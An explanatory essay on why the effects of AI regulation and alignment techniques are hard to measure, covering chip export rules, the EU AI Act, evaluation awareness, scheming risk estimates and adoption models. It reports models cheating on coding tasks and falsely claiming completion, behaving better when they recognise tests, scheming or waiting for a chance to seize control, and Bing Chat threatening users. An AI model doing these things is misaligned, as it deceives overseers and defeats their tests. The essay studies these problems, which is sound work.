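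Regulators took longer to act on this knowledge. In January 2025, Brookings described remote access as a known weakness, and that month's AI Diffusion Rule was partly a response to Chinese companies' data centres abroad. After the Trump administration shelved that rule, the next attempt came 18 months later. BIS (2026) presented the new rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using chips in other countries.

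Under the rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of the government's measure of processing performance, equal to roughly 750 H100 chips. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American-owned. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

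The Institute for Progress's forecast could help supply the missing counterfactual, because it came before the rule. If Chinese companies are renting far less than the predicted third of their compute at the end of 2027, the rule will be one likely reason. This comparison would be much weaker than an experiment, because the forecast may have been wrong, companies may hide their rentals, and more H200s may arrive from Hong Kong and reduce the need to rent. But for most of the earlier controls, nobody can make even this comparison.

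### The EU AI Act: no results before 2028

The EU AI Act has a firmer timetable for learning than the chip controls, but it has produced less evidence so far. Its bans, which have applied since February 2025, cover practices that few companies engaged in openly, such as scoring people's general social behaviour. A lack of reported cases could therefore mean that the bans work, that violators hide what they do, or that there was little to ban. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their developers until August 2026. So far, regulators can mainly learn from these rules which documents the companies have produced.

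Outcome data on high-risk systems can't exist before the rules for them start, in December 2027 for hiring and August 2028 for medical devices. If officials need six months to collect and analyse the data for the full evaluation due in August 2029, they will have 14 months of experience with hiring systems and six with medical devices. They will therefore be able to learn a good deal about costs, paperwork and the readiness of national authorities, but almost nothing about rare accidents. By the earlier calculation, detecting even a cut in serious incidents from 40 a year to 20 would require about 13 months of data both before and after the rule took effect.

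Evaluators may have more trouble with the period before the rules than with the period after them, because they will probably have no regular count of earlier incidents. The Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of high-risk systems, so regular figures will probably begin at about the same time as the safety requirements.

The rules on AI in hiring offer a better chance of learning. Employers make many hiring decisions, so researchers could measure discrimination by sending companies matched fictional applications, without waiting years for rare events. They would need to do this before December 2027 to have a baseline. They could also compare new hiring tools with older ones, which stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly. That comparison would be imperfect, because older tools differ in other ways and companies may keep using them to avoid the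 rules.

The Act has earlier reviews, but these mostly concern the law's contents and administration. Every year the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028 it must also report on matters such as transparency rules and how well supervision works. From these reviews, officials can learn that a category is missing or an authority is understaffed, but not whether the law has made anyone safer.

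### The voluntary commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined later. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect them from theft, let outsiders report flaws and help people recognise AI-generated content. Because the commitments did not have to wait for a law, researchers could soon begin checking whether companies had kept them.

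*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over half. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies got zero.

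A company that scored zero may have protected its models well and said nothing, since publishing the details could help attackers. The scores therefore measure conduct only indirectly, through what companies disclose. They also can't show that the commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI, for example, had hired outside experts to test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would do such testing.

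Inferring risk from a company's conduct is harder still. A company can keep its promise to test a model thoroughly, publish alarming results and release the model anyway. Another may break the same promise with a model too weak to be dangerous.

Measuring the risk directly would usually take too long. Suppose each of the 16 companies has a 2% chance each year of having its model weights stolen, and better security halves it. The expected number of thefts falls from 0.32 a year to 0.16. By the same method as before, confirming the improvement would take about 140 years of data from before the change and another 140 from after it. Researchers who study compliance are measuring something they can observe within a useful time. How much a high compliance score indicates lower risk depends on how good the reasons are to think the promised actions work. Those reasons are good for securing model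 weights but weaker for safety testing, because a model can pass a test without being safe.

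## Why is it hard for alignment researchers to tell whether a technique works?

Alignment researchers usually get results much sooner than regulators do, because they can train and test a small model in a day. But they intend many of their techniques for future systems far more capable than today's, and they can't test the techniques on those systems yet. Once such a system exists, the most direct test is to deploy it and see whether it causes harm, but that harm could be the disaster the researchers wanted to prevent.

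Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* contrasts testing AI with testing cars. Carmakers crash test cars and drive new models on quiet roads, so most faults show up where they do little damage. A fault that slips through usually leads to a handful of accidents and a recall. An AI system can pass its tests and still be dangerous. It may have learned to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up, or it may behave well only while people can still shut it down. It may also be too weak to show the behaviour that will matter in its successors, much as experiments on mice can miss effects in people. And nobody has experience with systems far more capable than humans.

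### Direct feedback and safe feedback

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between how directly a test measures what matters and how safe the test is. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but they may die if it fails. Testing the drug on cells in a petri dish endangers no one, but a drug that works on cells may not work in patients.

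Medicine manages this trade-off by testing in stages, from cells to animals to a few volunteers to large trials. Each stage gives more direct evidence but is more dangerous than the one before, and a failure at any stage harms a limited number of people. Griffin thinks capabilities research, which tries to make AI more useful and powerful, has similar stages. Researchers can eventually use test scores or profits to answer even a vague question, such as whether a research idea is good. A careless company could lose money on a bad product, learn from it and try again.

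Alignment research may lack the later stages of testing, because developers cannot release a hostile superintelligence and then adjust its training after a catastrophe. Safer sources of feedback can be misleading. For example, if developers train an AI to produce alignment research that looks good to human judges, they may get research that convinces the judges but is flawed.

Griffin claims only that developers can get feedback on capabilities research without much danger, not that the research is safe. If developers can improve capabilities by trial and error but have to judge alignment through proxies, alignment may fall behind even if the problem is solvable.

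The trade-off is much milder for some failures. A chatbot that flatters people can do real harm, but its developer can release it, notice the problem and withdraw it, as OpenAI did. The difficulty is greatest for techniques meant to prevent irreversible harms.

### From proxies to a wrong safety assessment

Griffin's colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a longer argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026). They consider a plan to have AI agents do more and more alignment research, with each generation of agents helping to check the next. They argue that even if the agents don't sabotage the work, the plan could lead to a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. Much of the argument also applies to human researchers.

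The research is supposed to end in an estimate of how likely the next model is to scheme, meaning to covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues call this estimate an overall safety assessment. Developers want the risk to be low, but they also need the estimate to be accurate.

Researchers can't safely test an alignment technique by giving a powerful model the chance to do serious damage, so they use proxies, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model's network, and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how well these proxies predict the powerful model's behavior.

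Researchers have no clear criteria for judging whether an alignment technique works. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks like this fuzzy, in contrast to crisp tasks such as checking a mathematical proof, where experts agree on what counts as correct. A fuzzy task can still be easy to check. Few people could define exactly what a bus looks like, but almost everyone can recognise one in a photograph. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and they think interpreting alignment proxies is one of them.

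Scientists often make such mistakes, but later work usually corrects them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity changed their minds. The mistake delayed physics but endangered no one. In alignment, researchers may not discover that they overestimated a technique until a dangerous model has been released.

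Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-produced research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Training an agent on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are the ones they miss. Agents can also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to a model that it is being tested. And agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

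Current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. These figures cover cases that people caught, so they don't measure how many false results get past reviewers.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming. Together the papers look very reassuring, but if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory may make all ten fail.

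A study can miss scheming if it depends on a wrong assumption. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose researchers start with a 20% probability that a model is scheming. A safe model passes every study. Each study depends on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong. A scheming model passes half the time if the assumption is right and always passes if it is wrong, so it has a 55% chance of passing any one study (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1).

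Let q be the probability that a scheming model passes all n studies. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model which has passed them all is scheming is

0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8)

If the studies have separate, independent assumptions, q = 0.55ⁿ. If they all share one assumption, q = 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.1.

| Studies passed | Risk of scheming, separate assumptions | Risk of scheming, one shared assumption |
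|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 2.4% |

After ten studies, someone who overlooks the shared assumption will put the risk at about 1 in 1,600, when it is really about 1 in 40, or 2.5%. Ten more studies of the same type would barely change the real risk, but adding one study with a different assumption would cut it to 1.4%.

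If the assumption the studies share had a 30% chance of being wrong, the risk could never fall below 7%, however many studies the model passed. The assessment then depends mainly on how much researchers trust that assumption, which the studies themselves can't test.

Researchers may not know which assumptions they share. They could keep the connections between papers simple by basing the assessment on a few key ones, but then they would have to trust whoever chose them. The connections can also change suddenly. For instance, if a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

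### Two good results for GPT-4o

OpenAI's evidence for its April 2025 GPT-4o update had a similar weakness. The model did well in both offline evaluations and A/B tests, but the two gave less separate support for release than they appeared to. OpenAI later explained that none of its release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems. The A/B tests partly relied on the same assumption as the training, that an answer users like is a good answer, because they used side-by-side preferences, usage patterns and thumbs-up ratings.

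Different evidence came mainly from expert testers, some of whom had doubts about the model. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that decision "the wrong call".

This is easier to see in hindsight. How much weight the testers' doubts deserved depends on how often testers doubt updates that turn out well, and OpenAI did not report that. If they doubt half of all good updates, their doubts about this one were weak evidence of a problem. Still, the testers were judging more than whether users approved, so their doubts carried information that the ratings could not.

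The case also shows how hard it can be to trace a failure to its cause. The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought they might have caused the problem together. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. A week after the release, OpenAI could give only a tentative explanation, even with full access to its own model and training data.

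OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block a launch over behavioural problems even when A/B results were good. The new tests should make this failure easier to catch, but they will not reveal problems nobody has thought to measure, and OpenAI acknowledged that its evaluations would not catch everything. Old tests can also miss more of what matters as people use a model in new ways, and OpenAI had been slow to recognise how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

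### Models that recognise tests

A test can measure the right behaviour and still mislead researchers if the model can tell it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Cold Takes compares the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Investigators can test a car on the road, but giving an AI system a real opportunity to take control from people would not be a safe test.

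*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests. It used 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, including ordinary chats and coding work. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the person seemed to need help with a real problem. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one could work badly for another.

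Each model's score is how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89, Google's from 0.76 to 0.87 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83.

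These scores show what models can do when someone asks them directly. During an ordinary task, a model may not consider whether it is being tested, and one that does may behave no differently. The scores are also imprecise. Among real conversations produced by different models, the choice of model explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

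Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found little effect and another that found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

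Experiments that change a model's reasoning provide more direct evidence. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher reported that removing the passages in which a model reasoned about being tested made covert misbehaviour more common, while inserting such passages into other reasoning made it less common. Neither change had a complete effect, so other things also influenced the model's behaviour.

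Telling a model that it is being tested may affect some models much more than others. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a quick experiment in November 2026 with a task that tempts models to cheat. When a sentence was added saying that the task was part of a behaviour benchmark (a standard test), Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used only one task, and peralice called the results very tentative. The sentence may also have worked as a hint that cheating was unwelcome, which would be less worrying.

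Suppose, though, that recognition alone explains the difference for Fable 5.2, and that the model cheats in 34% of real tasks. If it recognises half of its tests, its measured cheating rate will be

0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × 34% = 20.5%

If a later version recognises 80% of its tests but is otherwise identical, the measured cheating rate will fall by about 40%, to 12.4%. A developer who had tried a new safety technique in the meantime might credit the technique, although the model's behaviour in real use had not changed.

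Awareness can make a model look less safe as well as safer. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it has recognised a simulation in which its actions have no real consequences. A developer therefore needs to know both the direction and the size of the effect. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 provides little or no estimate of either. Anthropic does report that in 43% of audit records, signals inside the model suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

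*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluations were unreliable. That may have been the right decision, but it left the developer with less evidence about the model.

### The case for ordinary experiments

Despite these difficulties, many alignment researchers think they get plenty of useful feedback. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* divides research by how people can evaluate it. In some work, they only have to check whether a number went up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they can test explanations through experiments, predictions or mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and long-range forecasting, they mostly have to think and argue, and people have a much poorer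 record of settling disagreements there.

Carlsmith counts relativity as normal science because physicists could test its predictions, even though it was a great conceptual advance. The division therefore does not depend on how original or abstract an idea is.

Carlsmith puts much alignment research in the same category. For example, researchers have tested whether training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave elsewhere, and whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They can repeat such experiments quickly, examine every part of a model's network and change it to see what happens. Neuroscientists have nothing like this access to human brains. If the researchers' explanation is wrong, they can often find out by running another experiment.

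*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, provides some of the best evidence for this view. AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations, in small open models. Each problem had three to five benchmarks. The agents could see their scores but not the test questions, and they could try many methods because each took only about 30 minutes of training.

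For all ten problems, the best method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and in most cases to open-ended conversations with an AI auditor. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This is consistent with the example of the ten studies, where one different test was more informative than many similar ones.

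The agents' best method also beat the best idea from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems the researchers worked on. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose methods. The comparison favoured the agents, since they could revise their methods after seeing results and the researchers could not. Chen and colleagues also reported the best of about 150 methods, which makes a lucky score more likely.

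Some losses in ability may have been too small for the tests to confirm. After training, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, but each fall was within the margin of error, so the methods passed the check for lost abilities. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in 1,000 times. The tests shared questions, so they were not fully independent, but the pattern suggests a real loss.

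Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to research without good benchmarks, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues. The two papers are compatible because agents can do well on problems that people know how to measure while people still judge other problems poorly. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

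Supporters of the experimental approach can also argue that each new generation of models tests the methods developed on the last. If models improve in small steps, a technique should fail in minor ways before it fails dangerously. Many techniques also depend on an ability that researchers can check early. For example, if a safety plan requires reading a model's intentions from its internal activity, researchers can find out now whether they can do this with a harmless model. If they can't, they should not rely on the plan.

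This is a strong argument that current experiments have value, but it gives less reassurance about the next model, partly because there have been few generations. Suppose a technique has worked on five generations in a row, and that we considered every failure rate equally likely before seeing any results. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 1 in 7 chance that the technique will fail on the sixth. Even that estimate assumes the sixth model resembles the others. A model that behaves well only until it has a realistic chance of taking control would give no gradual warning, and its good record would show only that it had not yet had that chance.

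Carlsmith accepts that experiments will not be enough. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgement, which is partly conceptual work. Researchers can usually verify a gap that an AI reviewer points out in a safety case, but they have no simple way to verify its report that nothing is missing.

Carlsmith hopes to use experimental research to improve people's judgement on conceptual questions. For example, researchers could withhold recent results in string theory from an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach those results. This would show whether a method helps people judge work they don't fully understand. Researchers would still have to decide whether success in string theory is strong evidence that the method would help people judge the safety of a new AI system.

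### Would a score help alignment auditing?

Some researchers want more alignment work to have measurable results. One proposal uses alignment auditing, in which people or AI agents examine a model for hidden flaws. Researchers deliberately train a flaw into a model, called a model organism, and auditors try to find the flaw without being told what it is. The share of flaws they find could be used to measure the whole field's progress.

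Supporters of a common score for alignment techniques argue that researchers get too little feedback on which approaches work. Without an agreed measure, a few prominent people strongly influence what everyone else studies, and newcomers struggle to know what is worth doing. A common score would let researchers compare tools and track improvement over several years. It would also test claims of deeper understanding, since someone who understands how models hide flaws should be able to find more of those flaws.

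Critics reply that a bad measure is worse than none, because it draws people towards the wrong work. Major discoveries are hard to plan for and often change which questions seem important. If physicists had settled on a measure of progress soon after Galileo, they might have missed much of what came later. The critics think newcomers are right to be unsure what to work on, because researchers do not yet understand the subject well enough.

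Both sides agree that bad measures do harm, so much of their disagreement is about whether testing on planted flaws is a good measure. Its important advantage over most alignment proxies is that the researchers know the right answer, because they planted the flaw. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that develops naturally, especially if the model acts to conceal the natural flaw.

A low score would therefore be more informative than a high one. If auditors find only 30% of planted flaws, nobody should rely on them to clear a powerful model. If they find all of them, that still does not show that a model which passes the audit is safe, so the next step is to test the auditors on harder and more natural flaws.

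### What researchers can test now

In Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, the company's alignment researchers wrote that their measurements focused on "relatively surface-level properties" of models. They considered these sufficient for the chatbots of the time, but not for future systems working in high-stakes situations that nobody could anticipate. For a technique meant to reduce deception, the claims range from easy to impossible to test:

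| Claim | Can researchers test it now? |
|---|---|
| It reduces deception on chosen benchmarks | Yes, often within hours |
| It also works on new benchmarks and somewhat larger models | Yes, as Chen and colleagues did |
| It lasts through long further training | Yes, but this takes more time and computing power |
| It works when the model does not recognise a test | Partly, by changing the clues or simulating real use |
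| It removes deception instead of hiding it | Partly, by examining the model's internal activity or planting known flaws |
| It will work on systems far more capable than the people checking them | No, only on substitutes such as weak models supervising stronger ones |
| It will stop a model from taking a real opportunity to seize control | No, because the test could cause the disaster |

Some of these answers will change as models improve. When Cold Takes described the problem, AI systems were not advanced enough to show much of the deception that worried researchers. Current systems are, so researchers can now study that deception directly. But they will not be able to test the claim about seizing control in the same way, because the more capable a model is, the more dangerous it would be to give it a chance to seize control.

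## Should regulators act before the effects of AI are known?

Nobody can safely test whether a technique will stop a future AI system from seizing control, so regulators can't wait for that evidence. They could wait to see many of AI's other effects, but by then they may have lost the chance to change course. David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described this problem in 1980. Genus and Stirling quote his central claim in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. People can control a technology while it is new, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow".

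A technology gets harder to control partly because people and institutions adjust to it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that groups form with an interest in keeping it. For example, schools that have reorganised their teaching around chatbots may find it very hard to go back, even if they learn that students are worse off.

Collingridge's answer went beyond predicting harms better. Genus and Stirling list other remedies, including keeping several technologies available, choosing ones that tolerate mistakes, and preferring many small installations to a few very large ones. These make a wrong decision easier to correct.

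### The evidence dilemma

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem for AI, which they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks.

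The dilemma is harder for some risks than for others. For instance, Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media. For risks that depend on future abilities, researchers rely more on theory, modelling and laboratory studies. Tests before release have also become less reliable because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

In 2025, several AI companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. They acted before the risk was confirmed, but chose a precaution that let them keep most of the benefits.

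### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists have framed the dilemma as a question of how fast society should adopt a technology that may prove harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, such as disinformation that damages democracy. If it does, some industries that have switched will be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become by then.

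In this model, society learns simply by watching time pass without a disaster. If μ is the probability that a disaster will eventually come, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, then

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In Acemoglu and Lensman's main example, the estimated probability that the technology will eventually cause a disaster (μ) starts at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate of 5% a year (λ). After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

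Because evidence that the technology is safe arrives slowly and some mistakes are permanent, society does best to adopt it gradually, starting where a disaster would do the least damage. In the example, a disaster would cause damage worth one to five times an industry's output, and half of the industries using the new technology could not return to the old one. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8%.

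A better technology should be adopted more slowly if the damage it could do is large. One reason is that the potential damage grows with the technology's abilities. The other is that faster growth makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. If the technology would still produce more than it destroyed, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it faster.

The model is more useful for showing why possible permanent damage is a reason to go slowly than for its timetables, which shouldn't be treated as forecasts. By its formula, no industry should switch for the first 18 years at the slower rate of improvement, or for the first nine at the faster one. Yet almost a billion people were already using general-purpose AI by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues.

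It also depends heavily on the assumption that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by pointing out that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. But they acknowledge that early use might help society learn, which could justify experiments in a few industries.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption, that people can discover a technology's harm only by using it. In its two-period model, if a third of the economy adopts a harmful technology in the first period, the chance of discovering the harm before the second is one in three. That chance is zero if nobody adopts the technology and 100% if everyone does.

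Let b be the benefit of full adoption in each period, d the damage if the technology is harmful, and δ the weight society gives to the second period. Suppose that d is larger than b. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile only if μ, the probability of harm, is at most b/d. If society can learn from use and then withdraw the technology, the limit rises to

μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

(Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its derivation gives a plus.) Between the two limits, society should accept an expected loss in the first period for what it will learn.

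If nobody can withdraw the technology, the possibility of learning makes optimists more cautious, because they may discover a harm they can't stop. Moderately pessimistic people may still want a little early use. Gans also considers "lab learning", in which evidence comes from testing outside the market, so adopting the technology early adds nothing to what society knows.

### A two-year example

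Suppose an AI system would bring benefits worth €4 million a year, with a 50% chance that it would also do €10 million of damage a year. On average it would lose €1 million a year, so a regulator who could learn nothing more should never allow it.

Now suppose that one year of use will show the regulator whether the system is harmful, and that the regulator can then withdraw it. Allowing the system immediately costs €1 million on average in the first year. There is a 50% chance that the system is safe, in which case it brings in €4 million in the second year. Otherwise, the regulator withdraws it, which prevents further losses. The second year is therefore worth €2 million on average, and the two years together are worth €1 million.

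If the system can't be withdrawn, the average loss is €1 million in both years. If a laboratory can supply the evidence instead, the regulator can avoid the first year's loss by holding the system back until the results arrive.

| Source of evidence | Can the system be withdrawn? | Allow it now | Hold it back for a year | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Yes | +€1 million | 0 | Allow it now |
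| Use | No | −€2 million | 0 | Never allow it |
| Laboratory | Yes | +€1 million | +€2 million | Hold it back |
| Laboratory | No | −€2 million | +€2 million | Hold it back |

The benefits, the damage and the probability of harm are the same in every row. Two people could therefore agree on how dangerous the system is and still disagree about whether to allow it.

Real laboratory tests can miss harm. If p is the chance that testing would catch a harmful system, and the regulator allows any system that passes, then holding the system back is worth 3p − 1 million euros. If a year of use would still reveal whether the system is harmful, holding it back is better than allowing it now only when p is above two-thirds for a system that can be withdrawn, or above one-third for one that can't. A test that catches half of all harmful systems would therefore justify holding back a model whose developer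 publishes its weights, since nobody can recall those, but not a chatbot that its developer can change overnight.

A small trial may help when evidence comes only from use and adoption is permanent. The regulator could first allow the system in a tenth of the market, then everywhere if no harm appears. This trial is worth running if it has at least a 41% chance of detecting real harm, but in Gans's model a trial that small would have only a 10% chance. It might well reveal a common harm, but probably not a rare accident.

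The example also assumes that a year is long enough for harm to appear. If the damage took three years to show, a harmful system would look like a safe one after the first year. That year of use would falsely reassure the regulator, and withdrawing the system might be much harder by the time the regulator discovered the damage.

Laboratory testing has a different weakness in that it can miss how people change their behaviour. Gans gives the example of AI in education, which may make assessment harder and discourage students at first, but give them new ways to learn in the longer term. Holding it back on the basis of early tests could delay those benefits.

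Reversibility depends partly on policy. Gans suggests funding several approaches to building AI, so that regulators have an alternative if the leading approach proves harmful. This resembles Collingridge's advice to keep several technologies available.

Acemoglu and Lensman point out that companies tend to adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage they cause. This could be true even if there is a strong case for rapid adoption. Companies may also adopt AI for the wrong uses first. For example, AI disinformation could be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax on AI would slow adoption without changing which industries go first. Temporarily banning the most dangerous uses could change the order, but regulators would need some idea of which uses those are.

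### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In the models, society learns something by waiting, or at least by using the technology. But Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that much of the evidence may never appear without regulation.

Some politicians and researchers wanted stronger evidence before governments regulated AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, saying that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt highly committal policies.

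Casper and colleagues argue that companies control much of the evidence and have reasons to keep it private. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions that led to it. Lawyers also warn companies against writing down dangers, because the documents could help someone who sues them. Regulators who wait for companies to volunteer such evidence may therefore never get it.

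Researchers also study some harms more than others. Openly offensive statements by a model are easier to measure than subtle differences in how it describes social groups. A record of success can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before exploding on its tenth, and Casper and colleagues think the earlier successes made engineers more willing to neglect warnings.

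Casper and colleagues distinguish two types of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they do their work, for example by requiring them to assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because the rules would produce more evidence.

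"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes 15 measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, it judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, and the United States and the United Kingdom only one each, a government AI institute.

Supporters of evidence-based policy have since made similar proposals. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about safety, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also recognise that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. So both sides now want governments to adopt rules that produce evidence rather than wait until the science is settled.

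People disagree over how much evidence a government needs before it restricts AI directly. Supporters of a high standard want evidence of the marginal risk, which is how much AI adds to the danger from existing tools such as search engines. This requirement can keep regulators from blaming AI for an old problem. But Casper and colleagues note that any estimate of future marginal risk is partly speculative, so strictly requiring such evidence could rule out action on risks that have not yet appeared.

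Casper and colleagues are probably right that process rules are usually less burdensome than bans. In the two-year example, such a rule could raise p, the chance of catching a harmful system, while leaving the regulator free to allow the system. But process rules still impose some burden, and companies can fill in forms without learning or revealing much. A disclosure rule is useful only if someone can interpret the information and has the power to act on it.

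The argument is partly about motives. Casper and colleagues report that the 2024 article did not disclose the company ties of five of its 17 authors. Its publishers later added a general note about unlisted affiliations. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to check the article's claims carefully, but they don't make it wrong to demand a high standard of evidence.

### Late lessons and false alarms

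People who favour early action often point to hazards that governments ignored for too long. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, describes 14 of them. The first reports of radiation injuries date from 1896, and the first clear warning about asbestos came in 1898. The agency dates the warning about CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, to 1974. It argues that prevention has obvious, immediate costs, while the costs of doing nothing come later and are harder to assign to anyone.

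All 14 cases were false negatives: there were warnings, but nobody took preventive action. Such cases can show how governments overlook a real danger, but not how often warnings prove correct. Someone who collected 14 false alarms instead could draw the opposite conclusion. The agency had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution, but received none that it considered suitable.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the agency's second volume, Hansen and Tickner found 88 alleged false alarms, mostly in books by critics of regulation, and checked them against scientific reviews. They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if regulators had acted and there was now high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

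| Hansen and Tickner's judgement | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk would create another one | 6 |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 |

The four false positives were a 1976 swine flu vaccination programme, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American regulators' reluctance to approve food irradiation, and extra planting of corn in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare and that fear of them should not prevent justified precautions.

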